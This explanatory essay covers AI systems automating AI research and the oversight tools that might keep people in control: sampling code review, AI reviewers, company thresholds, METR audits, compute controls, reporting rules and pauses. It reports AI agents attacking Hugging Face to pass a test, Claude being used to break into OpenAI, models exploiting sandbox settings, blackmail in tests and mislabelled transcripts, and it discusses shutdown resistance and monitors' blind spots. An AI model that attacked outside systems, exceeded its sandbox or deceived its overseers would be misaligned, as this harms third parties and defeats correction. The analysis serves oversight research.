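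The title overstates the companies' plans. They have announced that they will hand over work, but in Piper's scenario a company still authorises each new model for internal release. Piper also calls this the plan for next spring, although the OpenAI post she quotes gives a date a year later. Her argument doesn't depend on either point, however. Authorisation protects people only if those who give it can find out when they should refuse.

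Executives already approve work that they cannot check themselves, such as the design of a bridge, but they can get a second opinion from an independent engineer who has a reputation to protect. A second opinion adds much less assurance if every available reviewer is a copy of the model that did the work, or was trained on its output.

Anthropic already relies on Claude to search for Claude's misconduct and to grade how much of Anthropic's research Claude leads. There is no sign that Claude slanted either result, and the search found the known incidents again, which was a partial test of it. But in case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, one model mislabelled a transcript and another coached a stand-in for a human. Anthropic reports substantial progress against the misaligned behaviour it found in earlier tests involving blackmail. A company in Piper's scenario would still need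 a way to tell whether such conduct had stopped or had become harder to see.

### Objections to "rogue" AI

Moody says that describing agents as "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism that obscures important issues. The word suggests that agents are rebelling to pursue their own goals, but the Hugging Face agents were trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set. However, Moody also quotes Cotra's account of agents pressing one another to make sacrifices, and admits that it is hard to find other words for such human-like behaviour.

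The objection to calling AI systems rebels makes the description more accurate but doesn't remove the danger. Engineers may still no longer understand how their company trains its models, and a flawed grader may still pass its preferences on to the models it grades. The objection applies mainly to escapes, where it draws attention back to the people who set the tests and built the barriers.

Other critics blame those people directly. Scribner reports that some industry figures see the recent incidents as evidence about the conduct of OpenAI and other companies. Scribner also reports that independent researchers used Claude to break into OpenAI in July. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic blames a misunderstanding with a testing partner for leaving a test environment connected to the internet. Claude's instructions described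 a simulation without internet access, which makes these incidents weaker evidence of misalignment.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* supports part of this explanation. Monitors found no case of a model breaking out of Anthropic's own sandbox, a closed test environment, to reach outside resources. They did find that models had used faulty settings, but this compromised no outside systems.

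Better security would reduce AI agents' access, but not their tendency to use whatever access remains. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' view that stronger security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Security also does little to preserve human skill or make AI advice trustworthy. A company could run its closed loop on a completely isolated network and still approve a misaligned successor.

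Higgins (2026) writes in *Hyster-AI* that worries about all-powerful models spiralling out of control "aren't based in actual reality", but grants that self-improvement is concerning on the face of it, because misaligned behaviour could spread into new and more powerful models. This inheritance problem doesn't depend on any model being all-powerful.

### Whether AI systems would seek power

Another reply is that AI systems have no inherent drive for power. Evolution gave animals reasons to survive and compete, whereas a model has only the tendencies that training produces. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* makes a related criticism of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, saying that it barely argues for its assumption that nobody could soon build a superintelligent system without giving it the ability to form and pursue long-term goals. A system might be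 superhumanly good at answering questions honestly and have no other goals.

The usual response is that power is useful for almost any goal. A system that doesn't value its own survival might still resist shutdown because staying on would help it finish its task. Scribner mentions this theory and says researchers saw signs of such behaviour in the Hugging Face attack.

So far the evidence partly supports both sides. METR found that no agent had made an egregious bid for long-term power, which fits the view that a drive for power does not appear automatically. But the Hugging Face agents attacked another company just to score well on a test. If the no-drive view is right, a lasting escape is less likely, because a system that pursues only its current task has little reason to keep running afterwards. The lack of such a drive offers less protection against temporary escapes like the one in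 July.

It also barely addresses the less visible ways of losing control. People can lose skills by relying on a tool that has no goals of its own, and a tendency to please graders can spread through training data as easily as a tendency to seek power. A system that only answers questions is also a poor model of an automated researcher. A closed loop would need systems that pursue a goal for weeks and overcome obstacles on their own, so developers would have a reason to train for the persistence that Anthropic found troublesome in October.

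### Safety research or a halt

The most hopeful reply is that aligned systems would solve the problem themselves, since they could do safety research as quickly as they improved capabilities and stop if they could not make a successor safe. Chan and colleagues accept that AI could speed up safety research. Anthropic's agents have already beaten two human researchers on one safety problem, although the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

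If the first systems in the loop are aligned, automated safety research could help most with inherited misalignment. These systems could look for faults in each successor and design better checks. In the toy calculation, checks that catch nine in ten failures cut the chance of losing a trait from 18% to 2%. But this depends on the systems doing the safety research still having the trait they are supposed to protect. Systems that had lost it might work less hard to restore it, or might not notice it was missing.

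AI safety research could even increase people's dependence on AI. If AI systems find the faults, design the tests and explain the results, human researchers get less practice, but they still have to decide whether to believe the explanation.

A little evidence suggests that a system might refuse to take part in something harmful. A discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong quotes one agent in the Hugging Face incident that called another agent's activity "malicious" and decided not to join. About 700 agents still took part in the attack. One agent's refusal protects people only if the others also stop or somebody in charge hears about it in time.

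A halt would also work only if the company accepted it. Managers who thought the system was being too cautious could switch to an earlier version or train the refusals away, and competition would encourage them to do so. If the system resisted, it would be acting against the people responsible for it, even if its reasons were good. If it never halted, the company could not tell from that alone whether the system's successors were safe or the system had stopped detecting their faults.

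## What oversight can still do

Anthropic expects that if AI systems took over all of its research, its staff would spend most of their effort overseeing and checking the work. That would keep people in control only if they could check enough of the work to notice a serious problem and then stop it.

### How much of the work people can check

The share of work that people can review equals their reviewing capacity divided by the amount of work. Suppose engineers produce 1,000 code changes a week, which is as many as a review team can read. If output grows eightfold, as output per engineer did at Anthropic, and the team stays the same size, it can read only 12.5% of the changes. At the 45-fold growth Anthropic reported for the third quarter of 2026, it could read 2.2%.

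A small share is enough to find common faults. If 1% of changes contain the same fault, the chance that a random sample of 300 changes includes at least one of them is

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The result is about the same whether the company produced 8,000 changes or 8 million, so people can keep track of the general quality of the work however fast output grows.

Rare faults are much easier to miss. If a single change out of 8,000 corrupts the tests for the next model, a team that reads 1,000 changes at random has a 12.5% chance of seeing it, and might not recognise it. If there are 45,000 changes, the chance is 2.2%.

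The team can improve its odds by first reading the changes that could do the most harm, such as those that affect training data, tests or the permissions of AI systems. If a tenth of 8,000 changes are this sensitive, the team can read all 800 and still sample 200 of the others. If a tenth of 45,000 are, it can read fewer than a quarter of those 4,500. At that volume, the company would probably have AI decide which changes are sensitive.

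### AI reviewers

AI can review every proposed change to a codebase, and Claude already does this at Anthropic. In the company's test on old code, Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents.

Suppose, for example, that people catch 60% of the serious faults in the changes they read, and that faults increase in proportion to the amount of code. Suppose also that the AI reviewer catches a third of the remaining faults, including those in changes people don't read.

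| Situation | Faults | Caught by people | Caught by AI | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before output grew | 100 | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Eight times the output, people only | 800 | 60 | 0 | 740 |
| Eight times the output, with the AI reviewer | 800 | 60 | 247 | 493 |

Even with the AI reviewer, about 12 times as many faults get through as before. To bring the number back to 40, the reviewer would have to catch about 95% of the faults that people miss.

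The 60% is only an illustration, and the one-third figure may be too low for this purpose. It comes from bugs that Anthropic's engineers had missed, while unread code should also contain many easier ones. Better models may also write code with fewer bugs.

The company then has to find out whether it can trust the reviewer. It can plant known faults and count how many the reviewer finds, although this tests only the kinds of fault someone thought to plant. People can also check a random sample of the changes the reviewer approved. If they check 300 and find no faults, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the approved changes are faulty. In a week with 8,000 approved changes, that could still leave almost 80 faulty ones.

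Both checks depend on people recognising faults, which gets harder as the work gets more advanced. Chan and colleagues call the reliable use of AI for oversight an unsolved problem. Anthropic concedes that it may fail to build and verify the tools needed to tell whether misalignment is shrinking or growing from one generation to the next.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, includes Claude's review of the chapter on misalignment. An extra reader may well find mistakes in a long document, but Claude is not an independent one, because the report covers risks from Claude itself.

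### Company thresholds

A company can check individual changes and still miss that its research as a whole is becoming too fast to oversee. Developers therefore set thresholds, levels of ability or speed at which they plan to take further precautions. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet this threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is for Anthropic to observe or expect an AI-driven doubling of its pace, provided the trend also seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

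On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". In the system card (a safety document that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated the day before the filing, Anthropic said it did not think this model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the system card covers only that model, while the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

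Acting on expected progress gives a company more time, because by the time benchmarks show that progress has doubled, the research responsible is already finished. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it happened. But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic does not say in the filing which models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when. METR saw some of the company's forecasts but could not publish them because Anthropic redacted them.

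Anthropic said it was still working out the implications of meeting the threshold. Its policy includes plans to record all critical development work and have AI search the records for security threats and worrying behaviour by staff or AI systems. The company also plans systematic alignment tests and risk reports that outsiders review. These measures would help people watch the research but would not slow it down. The policy recommends more demanding steps for the whole industry, but Anthropic says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

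A company can also change its own threshold. Three new versions of Anthropic's policy took effect between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and the August risk report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes. Such revisions can sensibly fix a poor definition without weakening the rule, but the public has to trust the company if it can change a threshold it is approaching.

Thresholds also differ between companies. Google DeepMind has separate ones for automating machine-learning research and for accelerating it. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch, the model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both as not reached. In October, FutureSearch estimated about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one by the end of 2027. Without a common definition, nobody can tell from such announcements which company is closest to recursive self-improvement.

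### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has twice reviewed Anthropic's own assessments of the risks from automated research. In the first assessment, part of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

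METR objected to the weak staff survey, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the company had overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before research was fully automated. METR said it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed in the end because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field.

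The first review therefore found that the conclusion was correct but the evidence for it was poor. It is useful for an outsider to discover this while the risk is low, because the same reasoning could produce a wrong answer about a more capable model. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public version of the report.

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as "low", but with noticeably less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best tests. The company had also discovered a gap in a safeguard against chemical and biological misuse that had lasted eleven months.

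In its review of the August report, METR judged the July models low-risk but plausibly past the early warning threshold. Both can be true because the threshold measures how fast the company is moving, and a company can double its pace before any of its models can cause a disaster. However, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not yet crossed the threshold in July.

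The public still learned something new from the review, because METR had read the private version of the report and thought the public version understated the acceleration.

How much a reviewer can tell the public depends on the terms of the review. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto it. Anthropic did not veto the review, made no redactions, and prompted only minor changes. But even an unused veto is a problem, because readers of a favourable review cannot tell whether the company has blocked unfavourable ones. In its November work on automated research, METR could at least tell readers where information was missing.

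### Separating routine development from self-improvement

Companies and regulators also have to decide which uses of AI need this much attention. An AI system that corrects a typing error in a training program is helping to build its successor, but that clearly doesn't warrant an inspection. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US nonprofit, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

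The same model can be safe in one configuration and dangerous in another, so it makes sense to look at configurations. If a model suggests changes to a training program and an engineer tests each one, people still control every step. If the company lets the same model choose the training data, write the tests and select the winning version, the model could pass on a fault without anyone noticing. A rule could require stronger safeguards for the second arrangement regardless of the model's benchmark scores.

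A rule about who decides would usefully add to Anthropic's test of speed, because a company could double its pace while people made all the important decisions, or let AI make them without getting any faster. But a company could easily satisfy such a rule on paper, for example by having a manager approve every new version without understanding it.

### Compute as a lever

A closed loop would not need human labour, but it would still need chips, buildings and electricity that people own and supply. This dependence gives people a way to stop it. A large data centre is hard to hide because it takes a long time to build and needs a lot of power. Its operator can stop individual jobs, and the power company can disconnect the whole site.

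Limiting compute slows software progress more when AI systems do the research than when people do. In Greenblatt's formula for software progress, the exponents are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If people do the research and lose half their compute, labour stays the same and progress slows by about 27%. If AI systems do the research, they run on the same chips as their experiments, so halving the number of chips halves both labour and research compute, and progress slows by 50%. These percentages are rough because the exponents describe research in which people still take part.

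An inspector at the gate can measure how much electricity a data centre uses, but cannot tell from this whether the chips are serving customers or training a successor model. Anthropic warns that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment. To know what to switch off, people need access to the company's records, or devices that reliably record what the chips are doing.

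They also need to notice the problem in time. Anthropic took 81 days to tell the Philadelphia police about Claude's false tip. In that time, a closed loop that produced a new generation every month would be well into its third. Stopping the machines then would prevent further damage but would not show which generation had introduced the fault. The company would need old models and detailed records to find a safe point to restart from.

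Switching off a whole data centre could be very expensive, since the same chips may serve customers. A company that would lose millions of dollars an hour will hesitate to do it over an ambiguous warning. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest that governments work with AI companies and data centre operators on ways to pause specific research jobs while everything else keeps running. They also suggest requiring some automated research to take place on networks with no outside connection. Stopping a system achieves much less if it can copy itself to machines elsewhere.

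Oversight of large data centres becomes less effective as software improves. If training efficiency rises tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today will need 10,000 in a year and 1,000 in two years. If efficiency rises threefold a year, the same run will still need about 11,000 chips after two years. A rule that applied only to the largest data centres would cover the first developer to reach a given ability, but might not cover those who reached it later with far fewer chips.

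Competitors can also undo the benefit of a pause. Suppose a company is six months ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for three months. If the rival continues at the same speed, the company loses half its lead. If the rival has just doubled its speed, the company loses its whole lead, and the most advanced systems then belong to a developer that did not pause. A pause may still be right if the company has found a serious fault, but it no longer gives everyone else more time.

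### Reporting and gaps in the law

People outside the companies can oversee AI research well only if they know what is happening inside. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use new research systems internally before anyone else sees them, so AI could take over much of the research without outsiders noticing. A law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover a research system the company never releases.

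According to Chan and colleagues, existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover the internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report. The rules they cite include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, New York's RAISE Act, and the European Commission's code of practice for general-purpose AI. They also cite a January 2026 paper by Kwon and Casper on this problem, *Internal deployment gaps in AI regulation*.

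They suggest that governments consider requiring companies to give regulators and outside auditors information on:

- **what limits progress**, such as shortages of compute or data, and how long training runs and experiments take
- **how far the loop has gone**, such as the share of research contributions that AI systems make and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient
- **how people oversee the systems**, including who decides to extend their internal use, which high-stakes research decisions they influence, and what incidents they have caused

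For the last of these, they draw on *Measuring AI R&D automation*, a March 2026 paper by Chan, Padarath and others. They also want governments to pay for independent measurement, so that the companies are not the only ones who can produce the figures.

Reporting is probably the cheapest of the outside measures, but the timing matters. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, warns in its *Technical primer* of 30 November 2026 that progress could outpace people's ability to measure what AI can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. If progress became ten times as fast, a quarterly report would cover as much progress as now takes two and a half years. A rule could instead require a report whenever something important changed, such as when a company first let a new model choose its successor's training data.

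### Auditors and inspectors

A company that writes its own reports can make mistakes or leave things out, as METR's reviews showed. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, therefore provides for outside auditors. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire them by the end of the year. METR's experience suggests that the value of these audits will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish, and on whether the company can veto their findings.

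Chan and colleagues would consider having governments go further, by requiring independent experts to test a system before a company uses it internally, or by placing auditors or supervisors inside some companies. They compare this with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises banks.

In *We must pressure AI companies*, a statement for the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, Brakel (2026) says that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had proposed on-site inspectors the week before. Brakel welcomes this but wants binding oversight, and warns governments against giving the companies a "liability shield" in return. A company would have less reason to be careful if an inspector's approval of its methods meant it could avoid paying for the harm it caused.

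An inspector inside the company could notice a problem much sooner than a reviewer who receives documents months later. But like the company's own staff, a handful of inspectors could not read 8,000 code changes a week. They would be more useful reviewing the few decisions that affect everything afterwards, such as whether to start a large training run or let a new model do research. They could ask for an explanation and delay the decision until they understood it.

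### Limits on the pace

Chan and colleagues also propose limiting how much capabilities can increase within a given time. This would address the speed of the loop directly, but regulators would first need an agreed way to measure capability. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the assumptions used, and a company close to a legal limit could choose whichever assumptions suited it.

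A minimum time between generations might be easier to enforce. If a company had to wait six months before using a new model to build the next one, it would have more time to correct a fault before passing it on. But the gain from each generation could still be very large. Companies would also be tempted to call a new generation an update to the old one, and regulators would often struggle to tell which it was, because post-training can greatly improve an existing model.

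Governments could instead make further development conditional on safety measures, such as reliable monitoring of automated research. They would not have to quantify capability, but somebody would still have to judge whether the measures are good enough. Chan and colleagues stress that governments must prepare such rules in advance, because an intelligence explosion would move faster than normal policymaking.

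### A verified pause

The most drastic measure is to stop, which companies have already done on a small scale. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 7 August that it had paused parts of the development of its Astra model after the model crossed a "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily also reports that on 18 August, following the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI said it would slow model development while it overhauled its research and training systems. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-6 Astra in September, so the pause was evidently short. It shows that a company can stop some of its work during a race, but doesn't show that the company could stop for long.

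Anthropic wants the world to have the option of slowing AI development. It expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, but it has not promised to. That condition may be very hard to meet. Several well-funded companies in more than one country would have to stop under the same rules, and each would need proof that the others had stopped. They would also have to agree on what starts the pause, what ends it, and who settles disputes.

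Anthropic compares an agreement to pause AI development with arms control. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed a whole class of missiles, shows that rivals can verify each other's compliance. But such verification systems took decades to build, and Anthropic doubts there is that much time. A secret training run could also be very valuable, because whoever continued while the others paused might take the lead.

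According to *DW11's Shortform* (DW11, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter to the US government. They asked it to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and some of Anthropic's founders, but no chief executives.

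Brakel wants countries to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. Brakel also wants countries to invest in hardware that could verify a later agreement between the United States and China. An immediate limit would rely on political pressure and the companies' honesty, because the hardware to verify it is not ready. Waiting for the hardware would make cheating harder, but AI systems might start improving themselves without human involvement before it is ready.

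### Costs and abuse

Slowing AI research would also delay its benefits. If automated research would have led to a new medical treatment a year earlier, a one-year pause would make patients wait longer for it. The case for slowing is therefore strongest when people have specific evidence of danger or when oversight is clearly failing, and weaker when they are only uncertain.

Oversight can create its own risks. Reports and audits gather valuable secrets in one place, and a leak could help less careful developers catch up. Anthropic gave a similar reason for its redactions. Regulators could reduce this danger by receiving some details in confidence, but the public would then have to trust more information it couldn't check.

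Strict rules could also burden companies that pose little risk. Chan and colleagues think the strongest reporting and auditing requirements are best justified for developers whose systems are at the frontier of automated research, or above some meaningful level of ability. A low threshold would impose heavy costs on small companies and universities, but a high one might miss a developer that had caught up using much less compute.

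The power to pause research is open to political abuse. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed system could let a government slow every company except one it favoured. That company might then gain a lead that no competitor, court or legislature could easily check. Officials could also present an ordinary commercial or political dispute as a safety emergency.

Safeguards against this kind of abuse tend to delay a pause. If a court has to approve the pause, a fast loop may continue for weeks. An official who can act alone could stop it within minutes, but may do so for bad reasons. A law could let an official order a pause of a few days, require the official to publish reasons, and leave any extension to a court. The limit on the first pause would have to be long enough for investigators to work out what the AI systems had been doing.
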